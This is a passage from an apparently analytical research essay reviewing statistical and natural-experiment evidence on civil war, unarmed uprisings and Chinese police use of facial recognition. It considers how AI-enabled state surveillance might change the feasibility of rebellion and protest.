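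In their revised 2009 analysis, Collier and colleagues largely stopped trying to infer what rebels wanted. Their feasibility hypothesis adapts the economist Jack Hirshleifer's idea that no profitable opportunity for violence goes unused. They now treated raw-material exports mainly as a source of funds for rebels, whatever the rebels' cause. The estimated effect of these exports was also much smaller than before, with the risk of civil war rising from 2.2% to 5.0% as exports went from zero to a quarter of national output.

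In the new study, Collier and colleagues divided the years from 1965 to 2004 into five-year periods and estimated the chance that a civil war would begin in a country in each period. Their core model used 1,063 observations from 172 countries, including 71 in which a war began. A country with average characteristics had a 4.6% chance of a war starting in a given period. As in the earlier work, income inequality and political rights did not predict war. Many of the variables that did predict it, such as income, could reflect either motive or feasibility, so the researchers put most weight on three new variables that are harder to explain as motives.

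The most informative result concerns former French colonies in sub-Saharan Africa, because their situation comes closest in the study to a change in feasibility alone. From 1965 to 1999, their risk of civil war was 2.6% per period, against a predicted 8.2% for otherwise similar countries. France kept military bases in the region and in practice guaranteed the security of governments there, so rebels might have had to fight the French army as well as their own country's. The guarantee gave people no obvious reason to like their governments more, and French intervention later fell out of favor because it had propped up tainted regimes.

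Collier and colleagues also found more war in mountainous countries. Mountains cover about two-thirds of Nepal, and its estimated risk is 7%, compared with 3.5% if it were flat. The third variable is the share of young men in the population, since rebel armies recruit almost entirely from them. Doubling that share raised the estimated risk from 4.6% to 19.7%.

### How firm the estimates are

The estimates for mountains and young men are weak. Chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one for mountains 14% of the time (p = 0.14), and as the one for young men 12% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if this figure is below 5%, or sometimes below 10%. The result for young men became clearer in some further checks, including one that filled in missing data to cover all 84 wars on the list. The result for mountains stayed about the same in all the checks.

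The French result is statistically stronger but depends on few events, since the core sample contains only about four wars in the protected countries. France might also have left behind calmer societies or better administration. To test this, Collier and colleagues added one variable for all former French colonies and another for all of sub-Saharan Africa. With both added, none of the three variables was significant, but the original remained the strongest and regained significance when they dropped the one for all former French colonies. Fearon and Laitin independently found a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa before 1990, with 0.65 wars per hundred country-years in former French colonies and 2.4 in other states. A French security guarantee is probably the best explanation, but neither study measured the guarantee itself.

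The two studies disagree about other variables. Fearon and Laitin found a significant effect of mountains, using much the same terrain data, and no effect of raw-material exports apart from oil. They also found no effect of ethnic or religious diversity, whereas Collier and colleagues found a highly significant effect of social fractionalization. This index combines the chance that two random people speak different languages with the chance that they differ in religion. Doubling it from 18% to 36% raised the risk of war from 4.6% to 6.7%. This result fits poorly with a theory that leaves out social divisions, although diversity is not itself a grievance.

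Collier and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with two imaginary countries that differ only in the three new variables. The first, with the French guarantee, half the average share of young men and no mountains, has a risk of 0.6%. The second, with no guarantee, twice the average share of young men and terrain as mountainous as Nepal's, has a risk of 32.9%. According to the model's coefficients, the share of young men accounts for more than half of the gap in log odds, so the contrast depends heavily on one of the less certain estimates.

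Collier and colleagues then compare one large country where rebellion is difficult with five small ones where it is easy. They give the large country a risk of 0.3% and put the chance of war in at least one of the small ones at 99.8%. The 99.8% appears to be an arithmetical slip, because five countries with a risk of 28.5% each would have a combined chance of about 81% (1 − 0.715⁵), which is still far higher than 0.3%. But a country with a 28.5% risk stays at peace in about seven periods out of ten, so even on these numbers it is an exaggeration to say that rebellion will occur wherever it is feasible. Collier and colleagues themselves call their evidence "not decisive".

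### Groups shut out of power

Critics of these studies argue that grievance failed to predict war because the researchers had measured it badly. An index of diversity, which counts languages and religions, gives the same score to a country whose ethnic groups share power and to one where a single group holds all the power and persecutes the rest. The Gini coefficient, the usual index of income inequality, compares individuals, so it can miss inequality between ethnic groups. National averages can also hide the persecution of a minority. Nathan cites research showing that about 40% of armed conflicts between 1946 and 2001 took place in less than a tenth of the country's area.

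*Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) measures ethnic groups' access to executive power directly. Nearly a hundred experts helped record how much of this power the leaders of each politically relevant group held in every year from 1946 to 2005. The categories ranged from monopoly, through senior and junior partnership in government, to regional autonomy, powerlessness and active discrimination.

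Cederman and colleagues list 124 ethnic conflicts. Some involved several groups, so there were 146 cases of a group entering a conflict. Powerless or discriminated groups accounted for 87 of these, autonomous groups for 32, and groups with a share of central power for 27. These counts don't give the risk for each kind of group, which also depends on how many such groups exist. In their statistical analysis, they found that conflict was more likely the more a group was excluded from power, especially if it had recently lost power. Conflict was also more likely if the group was large or had fought before.

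In a related study of whole countries, Wimmer, Cederman and Min confirmed that diverse societies were no more prone to conflict than others, but found more armed rebellion in states that excluded large parts of the population because of their ethnicity. So Fearon and Laitin could be right about diversity and still have underestimated the role of grievance.

Findings on economic inequality follow a similar pattern. Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug argue in a 2013 book that earlier studies dismissed grievance mainly because they used measures of individuals that had little connection to any theory of why groups rebel. In *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) built national measures of discrimination and wealth gaps between ethnic groups that predicted civil war much better than conventional measures.

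Wealth gaps can lead to war without deprivation, though. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011) reports that in very unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups whose wealth was near the national average. A rich group may resent supporting the rest of the country, but it can also better afford a war.

This research is strong evidence that grievance matters, but it measures something slightly different from the earlier studies. Cederman and colleagues count conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, and only half of these conflicts reached 1,000. They also study only ethnic conflicts, so their results provide little evidence about a population that is angry with its government but not divided along ethnic lines.

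### Why a common grievance predicts poorly

Grievance could be necessary for every civil war and still be nearly useless for predicting one. Suppose that 90 out of 100 countries have a seriously aggrieved group, that rebellion is feasible in only 10, and that war happens wherever both conditions hold and nowhere else. If rebellion is feasible equally often in countries with and without an aggrieved group, 9 countries will have a war, and removing every grievance would prevent all 9. But learning that a country has an aggrieved group raises its estimated risk of war only from 9% to 10%, while learning that rebellion is feasible there raises it from 9% to 90%.

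A statistical study of these 100 countries would find that feasibility dominates, because feasibility is what differs between them. If rebellion were feasible in 90 countries and only 10 had an aggrieved group, it would find that grievance dominates. Such results therefore depend on how common each condition is as well as how much it matters. Measuring exclusion group by group helps because exclusion varies more than general discontent does. Even so, Cederman and colleagues note that conflict occurred in only 0.45% of the years in which groups were politically mobilized or suffered discrimination.

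Repression creates another difficulty because it gives people a reason to rebel and also makes rebellion more dangerous. Nathan points out that these effects can cancel out, so that repression seems irrelevant even when both are large. In South Africa, decades of force against peaceful protest helped persuade the African National Congress to take up arms in 1961. Elsewhere, repression has crushed rebel groups before they killed enough people for their conflicts to appear on any list of wars.

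Cederman and colleagues hold that a group needs both motivation and the capacity to organize in order to rebel. Even on their account, an AI-equipped state that completely removed that capacity would end armed rebellion, however many people it excluded. If AI only made rebellion harder, their findings suggest that rulers would still raise the risk of rebellion by excluding more groups.

Grievance and feasibility can also strengthen each other. *Political Exclusion, Oil, and Ethnic Armed Conflict* (Asal, Findley and colleagues, 2016) found that conflict was more likely to begin among excluded groups with oil in their home area than among excluded groups without it. Oil may pay for a rebellion, and it can also add to the resentment of people who see the profits go elsewhere.

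### Newer tests

The usual statistical method for studying civil war treats a peaceful year in Botswana, where civil war is hardly conceivable, like a peaceful year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where peace may be a pause in the fighting. Dunne and Tian (2019), in *Conflict determinants in Africa*, studied 33 African countries from 1960 to 2013 with a method that separates the two kinds of peace. Political freedom was a significant predictor of less conflict under this method, but not under the usual one. They think that rich, permanently peaceful countries had made income look more important than it was and obscured the effect of grievances.

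Including political freedom improved prediction only slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.766 for minor conflicts with political freedom and 0.763 without it. They studied whether a conflict was under way in a given year, so their results don't separate why wars start from why they last.

*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traces how 15 excluded groups came to enter a major civil war for the first time between 1991 and 2021. In nine cases, the order of events fits the grievance theory. People organized against their exclusion, the government refused their demands or met them inconsistently, and war followed. In the other six, armed conflict came first and tended to produce the exclusion. Some of the correlation in earlier studies may therefore exist because war led to exclusion.

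Because all 15 cases ended in war, the study cannot show how often excluded groups stay peaceful. Some of the governments used indiscriminate violence, which increased support for armed resistance. Others alternated between concessions and refusal, which helped the groups to organize without satisfying them. Governments tended to make these mistakes when they lacked the means to identify actual dissidents, or to repress or accommodate their opponents consistently. This finding is close to Fearon and Laitin's account of insurgency, even though the study supports the grievance side.

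The same article describes a 2022 review by Hillesund and Østby, who found a robust link between inequality among groups and violent conflict but mixed evidence on nonviolent mobilization. Results from civil wars may therefore not apply to unarmed campaigns.

### What AI might change

None of these studies is about AI, but their variables suggest where AI could matter. In the table, the estimates per decade and the odds come from Fearon and Laitin, and the estimates per five years from Collier and colleagues. The last column is inference.

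| Predictor of civil war | Estimated effect | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, read as weak government | 18% risk per decade near the bottom of the income range, 1% near the top | Cheap surveillance and administration could give a poor state some of a rich state's reach |
| Mountains | 13.2% per decade in a country that is half mountainous, 6.5% in a flat one | Drones and automated image analysis could make rebels easier to find |
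| Large population | 16.4% per decade with 56 million people, 6.4% with 1.4 million | Software could replace layers of officials who keep track of local people |
| Many young men | Doubling their share raises risk from 4.6% to 19.7% per five years (p = 0.12) | Labor displacement could leave more of them without work and open to recruitment |
| Raw-material exports | 5.0% per five years at a quarter of national output, 2.2% at zero | Automated tracking of payments and shipments could cut off rebel funds |
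| Outside military guarantee | 2.6% per five years, against a predicted 8.2% | An ally could supply or operate security systems from abroad |
| Newly independent state | About five times the odds of war in the first two years | Probably little, since a disorganized government would struggle to run the systems |

Most of these changes would make rebellion less feasible, but labor displacement would make it more feasible by giving rebels more recruits. Rebels could also use drones and AI. A foreign guarantee can end, too. Collier and colleagues date the end of France's guarantee to a coup in Côte d'Ivoire that France decided not to reverse. A government that rented its security systems from an ally could lose them in the same way.

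The table leaves out the factor that AI would affect most directly, which is information. In Fearon and Laitin's theory, rebels survive because they know more than the government about what happens in each village, but Fearon and Laitin had no measure of this advantage. Nathan likewise complains that Collier and Hoeffler's earlier model considered the government's military strength but ignored its police, intelligence and surveillance. The statistics therefore support a theory in which information is crucial, but the studies did not test the effect of information. Research on phone coverage and insurgency comes closer to doing so.

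If the theory is right, accurate identification would help a government capture rebels. It could also let the government stop punishing bystanders, which would remove one of the grievances that lead people to join the rebels. Inaccurate identification could have the opposite effect, because a system that flagged many harmless villagers would be another form of indiscriminate repression. It might also lead officials to believe wrongly that they were being selective. Better information would do little to restrain an army that the government pays in loot.

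The income estimates give a rough upper limit on how far AI could reduce the risk of civil war. Suppose that AI gave a country near the bottom of the income range the same control over its territory as one near the top, and that such control explained the whole effect of income. The country's risk of civil war would then fall from 18% per decade to about 1%. Both assumptions favour a large effect. Higher income probably also reduces the risk by giving people more to lose, which surveillance would not do.

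Even this calculation assumes that a change within one country would have the same effect as a difference between countries, and the evidence for that is thinner. When Collier and colleagues compared each country only with itself over time, none of the slowly changing variables remained significant. Fearon and Laitin's income effect survived one version of a similar test but not another. Fearon and Laitin's data end in 1999 and those of Collier and colleagues in 2004, so neither dataset includes a state with anything like the AI systems at issue. A very capable system might eliminate hiding places altogether, which is outside the range of these data.

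Nearly all this research measures whether a war starts or is under way, so it treats a lower risk of war as an improvement. But a lower risk does not show whether governments have to heed their people, because peace may mean either that a government treats people well or that they have no hope of winning. Some tainted regimes stayed at peace under the French guarantee without treating their people well.

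*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* raises the possibility that rulers share power with groups that would be dangerous if left out. If so, some groups owe their place in government partly to their ability to fight, and AI that removed this ability would make them safer to exclude. But the article also cites the political scientist Philip Roessler, who found that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa were more likely to exclude threatening groups, because they feared a coup from inside the government more than a distant rebellion. For these rulers, the risk of civil war was already too weak a restraint to prevent exclusion.

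People can also remove their government in a country with almost no risk of civil war. In Fearon and Laitin's data, belonging to the Soviet bloc before 1991 predicts the absence of civil war perfectly. Yet in 1989 unarmed crowds helped bring down the governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

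## Data on mass unarmed uprisings

Campaigns to overthrow a government are now usually unarmed. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) counted 96 unarmed campaigns for regime change or independence that began between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the decade before. Armed insurgencies have declined since the 1970s. Research on guerrilla war therefore covers a shrinking share of the threats governments face, and its findings don't necessarily apply to crowds, strikes and boycotts. *Wealth and Rebellion* (Ustyuzhanin 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which population size was the only factor that predicted both armed and unarmed campaigns.

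### How the campaign data work

The best-known data come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), for which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan listed every mass rebellion they could find from 1900 to 2006. Before the project, Chenoweth doubted that civil resistance could work better than armed revolt. It had failed in Hungary in 1956, in Burma in 1988 and at Tiananmen Square, and Chenoweth thought the famous successes might be outliers.

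Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes the rules for counting campaigns and judging their success. A campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people and seek to overthrow a regime, not just reform it. It succeeded if it reached its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad. These rules exclude the American civil rights movement and make Indian independence only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave.

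The first version of the database, known as NAVCO, contained 323 campaigns. More than half of the unarmed ones succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth later counted 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019 and found almost the same result. Of the unarmed campaigns, 51% succeeded outright and another 16% had limited success, compared with 26% and 12% of the armed ones.

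Chenoweth explains the difference mainly by participation. Many people who would never join a guerrilla band will march, boycott a shop or stay home from work, so unarmed campaigns tend to be larger and more varied. A larger campaign disrupts more of the country's business. It also includes more people with ties to those the ruler relies on, which makes those supporters more likely to defect. In an interview with the Belfer Center, Chenoweth described rulers as completely dependent on the cooperation of people in their "pillars of support", which include civilian groups as well as soldiers and police. In South Africa, white business owners came out in support of the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan, labor unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government in 2019.

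Strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do, and countries with more manufacturing have more unarmed campaigns, according to research that the War Prevention Initiative summarizes.

### Feasibility without weapons

An unarmed campaign depends on numbers, coordination and the reluctance of armed forces to fire, not on mountains or rifles.

A campaign's cause limits how many people might join it. Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021) point out in *Violent and nonviolent tactics* that a minority seeking secession has far fewer potential supporters than a movement against a ruler whom nearly everyone dislikes. An unarmed campaign may therefore be feasible for most of a country's people but not for a small excluded group, even if that group has greater grievances.

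The armed forces' reluctance matters because a crowd has no other protection. ACOUP's *Against the State*, an essay on a military history blog, argues that insurgents and protesters have a similar strategy. Neither can defeat an army, so both try to wear down their opponents' will while keeping up their own. A movement lasts as long as it recruits people faster than the state can arrest or kill them. A strong army protects a ruler only if it obeys, which may be why Chenoweth and Stephan found no statistical link between a campaign's success and the country's military power, wealth or geography.

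AI would therefore affect armed and unarmed resistance differently. Drones that could find guerrillas in the mountains would add little to what a government already knows about a crowd outside parliament. Software that identified the organizers beforehand, or machines that could replace the police, would be much more useful against the crowd.

### The 3.5% figure

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that no government in the data had survived a campaign that drew 3.5% of the population at its peak. Activists came to treat this figure almost as a law. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million people.

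Chenoweth has since found two exceptions, which the Center for American Progress identifies as Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–2014. The Bahraini campaign failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Saudi Arabia sent troops to help put it down, and foreign soldiers are less likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the figure a description of past campaigns, not a prescription for future ones. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%, and organization and momentum probably matter about as much as size. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people are more willing to join a movement that seems to be winning, so an enormous crowd can be partly a result of a government's weakness. The figure therefore gives little assurance that mass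 protest would succeed against a government that could do without the cooperation of its pillars of support.

### Disputes over cases and coding

*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) seriously challenges the claim that unarmed campaigns work better than armed ones. Crabtree and Holbein reanalyzed the data and found that Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book had misreported some results in ways that favored civil resistance, and that the advantage did not hold up under modest changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the data fail to show a large and general advantage for nonviolence, not that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

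Campaigns do not choose their methods at random, which makes it difficult to compare their success rates. The forum discussion *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* gives a toy example. Suppose that causes' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that those with a chance below 10% turn violent, which triples their chance. The average unarmed campaign then succeeds 55% of the time and the average armed one only 15%, even though violence helped every group that used it. Chenoweth replies that the unarmed advantage remains after accounting for the regime's type, repression and military strength. That answers part of the objection, but organizers also know things about their prospects that are not in any dataset.

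Researchers may also have missed campaigns that left little trace. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reproduced the original results but argued that researchers could have overlooked cases by searching where information was easiest to find. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that reclassifying even a few campaigns can change the conclusions.

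Campaigns missing from the data are a bigger problem for the question about AI than the comparison between armed and unarmed methods. If a state stopped every movement before it reached 1,000 people, none of them would appear in the database as failures. The worldwide success rate could rise, because the remaining campaigns would be in countries with less effective police.

The usual label for these campaigns, "nonviolent", is also misleading. Ustyuzhanin cites research showing that protesters in most of them used sticks, stones or Molotov cocktails. Egyptians attacked many police stations in 2011, and about 30% of the protest events in Ukraine's 2014 revolution were violent or confrontational. The Czechoslovak revolution of 1989, by contrast, was bloodless. None of these campaigns fought as an organized armed force.

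Datasets also disagree about what counts as a campaign. For 1950 to 2019, NAVCO lists 239 unarmed campaigns, while a rival dataset based on work by the political scientist Mark Beissinger lists 126. NAVCO includes, for example, a few days of protest in Belarus in 2006, most of which drew only a few hundred people. Efforts like this nearly always fail, so counting them probably lowers NAVCO's success rate for unarmed campaigns. Overlooking other failed campaigns would raise the rate, and nobody knows which error is larger.

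### What predicts an unarmed uprising

National statistics are a poor guide to where unarmed uprisings will happen. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2017) compared four theories, which attribute uprisings to grievances, modernization, people's organizations and resources for mobilizing, or openings in the political system. It tested how well a set of variables for each theory predicted uprisings that had not been used to fit the model.

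Political opportunity was the best predictor of uprisings, and grievances and resources also had some predictive value. Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012, the years of the Arab Spring, with mixed results. They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to what people choose to do and less to structural conditions.

Opportunity and resources are both close to feasibility, so these results somewhat support the idea that feasibility matters more than grievance. The support is weaker than in research on civil war, because grievance did help predict unarmed uprisings. Kuran's theory of hidden preferences would lead us to expect these poor forecasts. But a government with AI might do better than Chenoweth and Ulfelder, who had only country-level data, because it could read people's messages.

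Civil war becomes steadily less likely as countries get richer, but unarmed revolution seems to be most likely in middle-income countries. Earlier researchers looked for a straight-line relationship between income and unarmed revolution and found none. Ustyuzhanin tested for a curve, using both NAVCO and the Beissinger data for 1950 to 2019, and found one. His coefficients put the peak at very roughly $10,000 a person, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices. A method that did not assume any particular shape also produced a hump-shaped curve.

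He attributes this to two opposite effects of rising income. It brings education, cities, means of communication and a stronger demand for political rights, which make mass protest easier or more attractive. But it also gives the state more money and better police, and gives people more to lose. In middle-income countries, the government is already strong enough that guerrilla war is unlikely to succeed, while people still expect to gain a lot from a change of regime. In rich countries, people can seek change through elections, or the government can afford to suppress them or buy them off.

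Saudi Arabia in 2011 is his example of how a rich state responds to protest. Activists called a "Day of Rage" for March 11 to demand reforms including a democratic parliament and an independent judiciary. One man turned up in the capital, and the police promptly arrested him. A few hundred people joined protests over the following days. The government dispersed them and announced a large social program, including two months' extra salary for civil servants. NAVCO would leave out a movement this small because its threshold is 1,000 people, even though the case shows a government controlling its population very effectively.

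The curve is based on comparisons between countries, so it is less reliable as a forecast of what happens when one country gets richer. About a third of the observations lacked some of the data. When Ustyuzhanin compared countries within the same region, his results were only marginally significant without estimates for the missing values, but much clearer with them.

AI could also separate the two effects of income. In the past, a state usually became richer and more capable as its people did. If AI displaced enough workers, a government could have the revenue and police of a rich country while most of its people had little income or bargaining power. Oil states are the closest existing case. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) argues that oil and gas wealth should make unarmed campaigns rarer, because would-be organizers expect to fail and would gain little by winning. Ustyuzhanin's results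 support this only weakly. Countries that produced more oil had somewhat fewer unarmed campaigns in most of his NAVCO models, but he found no clear relationship in the Beissinger data.

### The fall in success since about 2010

Unarmed campaigns have become more common but less successful. By Chenoweth's count, their success rate stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34%, compared with 8% for armed campaigns. About 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010, according to a page on the Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center.

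Simple success rates can mislead if conditions change or there are few cases. Dahl and colleagues therefore estimated how much a pro-democracy campaign raised a country's chance of becoming democratic, allowing the effect to vary between 1900 and 2019. They adjusted for income, population and how long the country had been autocratic. Campaigns had a clear positive effect only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, so the recent failure of protest to bring democracy is in one way a return to the pattern before the 1980s.

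The results for rulers' survival are a more worrying sign for popular resistance as a check on government. For most of the twentieth century, autocrats who faced a mass campaign were more likely to lose office, including cases where another autocrat took over. This relationship weakened, and by around 2010 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Dahl and colleagues consider this a sharper break with history than the fall in democratic transitions.

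Chenoweth (2020) attributes the decline mostly to the movements themselves. At its peak, the average unarmed campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organizers came to rely on street demonstrations, which can draw crowds at short notice through social media, and neglected strikes and the slow work of building organizations. Online organizing also made activists easier for governments to monitor. Violent fringes gave governments an excuse for repression, and the share of unarmed campaigns that had them rose from about a third to more than half.

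Dahl and colleagues checked several of the proposed causes against their own data. The figures for repression and control of civil society are averages for autocracies with campaigns, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Proposed cause | What Dahl and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Smaller campaigns | Size fell from the late 1980s to 2010, mostly while campaigns were effective, then rose |
| Less diverse campaigns | Fewer social groups took part in the most effective period, more from 2000 to 2010, then fewer again |
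| Leaderless campaigns | Coordinated leadership became rarer in the effective period and more common after 2010 |
| More violent repression | 0.63 in the 1980s, 0.54 in the 1990s, 0.45 in the 2010s |
| Tighter control of civil society | 0.62 in the 1980s, 0.48 in the 1990s, 0.51 in the 2010s |

None of these trends matches both the rise and the fall in effectiveness. The measures are crude, however. Campaign size is recorded on a six-step scale, whereas Chenoweth measured the share of the population, so smaller campaigns could still be part of the explanation. Dahl and colleagues also want an explanation that covers the whole century, and they object that social media cannot account for the weak record of protest before the 1980s. This requirement seems too strict, because the rise and the fall may have had different causes.

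They also reject the idea that recent campaigns took place in countries where they were less likely to succeed, partly because autocracies with campaigns were richer in the 2010s than in any earlier decade. But if Ustyuzhanin is right that higher income strengthens the state, richer autocracies may be harder to overthrow, and the shift toward richer countries could help explain the decline.

Smarter repression is harder to rule out than the table suggests. In 2020 Chenoweth thought governments might have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but found little historical evidence that this was the main cause. By 2025, Harvard Magazine reports, Chenoweth gave more weight to a decline in defections, especially by security forces. Governments now train soldiers and police not to sympathize with crowds, purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and bring in forces from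 abroad. An index of violence would not capture these changes, or surveillance that stops opponents early.

Dahl and colleagues lean toward explaining the pattern by changes in international politics and in what elites gain from reform. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to prop up friendly dictators. Later it worried more about terrorism, and China became an alternative source of support for autocrats. This explanation fits the timing of both the rise before the peak and the decline after it, although they present it as a suggestion, not a tested result.

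AI surveillance probably did not start the decline. The estimated effect of campaigns on democracy peaked just before 2000, and campaigns were already shrinking in the 2000s, years before police had accurate facial recognition. The decline shows that popular resistance can become much weaker even without AI. A government that adopted AI now would be adding it to methods that already work fairly well.

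### Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar

Both sets of statistics end in 2019, and several governments have fallen since. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes a wave of protests led by young people angry mainly about corruption.

In Bangladesh, security forces killed hundreds of people in July 2024. The killings increased public anger, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India in August. In Nepal in 2025, images of politicians' children showing off luxury goods helped set off a peaceful march, which rioters soon took over. Dozens of people died the next day as a crowd burned down parliament and politicians' homes. Activists then chose an interim government through discussions on the chat platform Discord. In Madagascar in 2025, protests over water and power cuts became more chaotic after police used tear gas and rubber bullets. The protests ended with a military coup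 against President Andry Rajoelina.

None of these governments had a surveillance system comparable to China's, so their fall is weak evidence about what such a system could prevent. They did have some control over communications. Bangladesh had an agency that intercepted calls and internet traffic, and it shut down the internet nationwide during the July protests. Nepal's government had blocked Facebook, YouTube and other major platforms a few days before the march. Shutdowns and platform bans affect everyone, not just protesters, and in Nepal the ban itself became a reason to protest.

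Better surveillance might have helped these rulers before the crowds formed, but a lack of information was no longer their problem afterward. Bangladesh's government used lethal force, which brought more people into the streets. Madagascar's president lost the army's support, and identifying the protesters would not have restored it.

Other governments survived the same wave by force. Chenoweth and Cebul report that a crackdown in Tanzania killed more than a thousand people in late 2025, that Moroccan forces arrested thousands, and that security forces in Kenya killed dozens and abducted activists. The mass killings in Iran in January 2026 fit the same pattern.

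The three successes are also too few to reverse the trend. Dahl and colleagues calculate that their finding of a decline would be substantially weaker only if about ten of the campaigns that failed after 2010 had led to democracy. Bangladesh and Nepal planned elections after their uprisings, but Madagascar got a military government. All three cases show that mass protest can still bring down a ruler.

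In Europe, protest has recently worked best where elections still function. *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (Mantoiu, 2026) reports that Bulgaria's government fell after three weeks of demonstrations and that a new election followed in April 2026. In Hungary that month, Péter Magyar's party drew on public anger at the failures of Viktor Orbán's government and defeated it. In Georgia, where the government is increasingly autocratic, protesters had demonstrated for 500 days by Easter 2026 with little success at home.

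Movements are also adapting to surveillance. Serbian students organized without leaders so that the government's supporters could not single anyone out. They forced the prime minister to resign in 2025 but were still demanding elections in 2026. Young people in Hong Kong invented ways to evade surveillance during the 2019 protests. Their lack of a formal hierarchy made the movement harder to suppress, but the authorities still went after many of its key organizers.

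## Natural and field experiments on surveillance and protest

Police buy surveillance equipment where they expect unrest, so heavily watched cities may have more protest than others even if the equipment reduces it. A natural experiment avoids this problem by comparing similar places where only some were exposed to a cause, for a reason the researchers did not arrange, such as the weather or the order in which a ministry rolled out a project. In a field experiment, the researchers create the difference themselves by assigning treatments at random.

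### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses data on nearly three million contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019. It matches the sellers with a list of 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software, and identifies 28,023 contracts in which one of these firms sold to a police force or another public security agency. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

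Beraja and colleagues take their record of unrest from GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports. It lists 9,267 local incidents in China between 2014 and 2020. Going by the averages they report, only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for policy change, and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Censorship could distort such a record, but Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and Radio Free Asia's counts are very similar.

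When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference in these data, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it.

Something else, such as an economic slump, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables and their combinations. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, but it predicted better on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because people then had something to protest about. Unrest that the weather helped to cause was also followed by purchases, and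 the estimated effect was nearly twice as large as the estimate that didn't use weather.

Police forces also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer officers and put a larger share of them in desk jobs. So the software was already replacing some patrol officers, who might one day refuse an order, but the police still needed people to interpret its output.

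It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest occurred across prefectures when the weather favored protest. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already accumulated more facial recognition technology. A one standard deviation increase in that technology cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have produced 20 extra incidents would produce 15. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought more cameras, but cameras without the software had no such effect.

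The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, although it passes the usual 5% test after an adjustment for population. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that police use of the technology, rather than a generally modern local government, was responsible for the result. But this check isn't decisive, because the estimates for police and non-police purchases are only about one and a half standard errors apart if treated as independent. Adjusting for earlier police hiring left the result almost unchanged.

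Beraja and colleagues counted incidents of unrest, not people, and estimated how strongly unrest responded to favorable weather. This is narrower than the finding as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described it, which was that fewer people protest once police have the technology. In quarters with average weather, prefectures with more facial recognition had almost exactly as much unrest as the others, and those with more of both facial recognition and cameras had somewhat more. This is unsurprising if police buy the technology where they expect trouble, but it means the study does not show how much unrest China would have had without it.

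In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm also produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were about three times as likely to begin exporting as firms whose first contract in a similar place came from another public body, though this result is less certain because very few firms exported at all.

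These findings suggest a cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, police money and data improve the technology, and the improved AI makes further unrest harder. Popular resistance could become less feasible over time even if no ruler plans this, including in countries that import the software. However, Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI yet.

These estimates concern the technology of 2013 to 2019, which matched faces and tracked movements. Current AI can also read and summarize what people write, so they are a poor guide to the size of its effect. In a later paper, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance in China makes ordinary people follow rules more closely, partly because they regulate themselves and observe each other, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their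 estimates of the risk. If the same applies to protest, a new system may deter people most at first, when they know least about it.

### More arrests and less welfare

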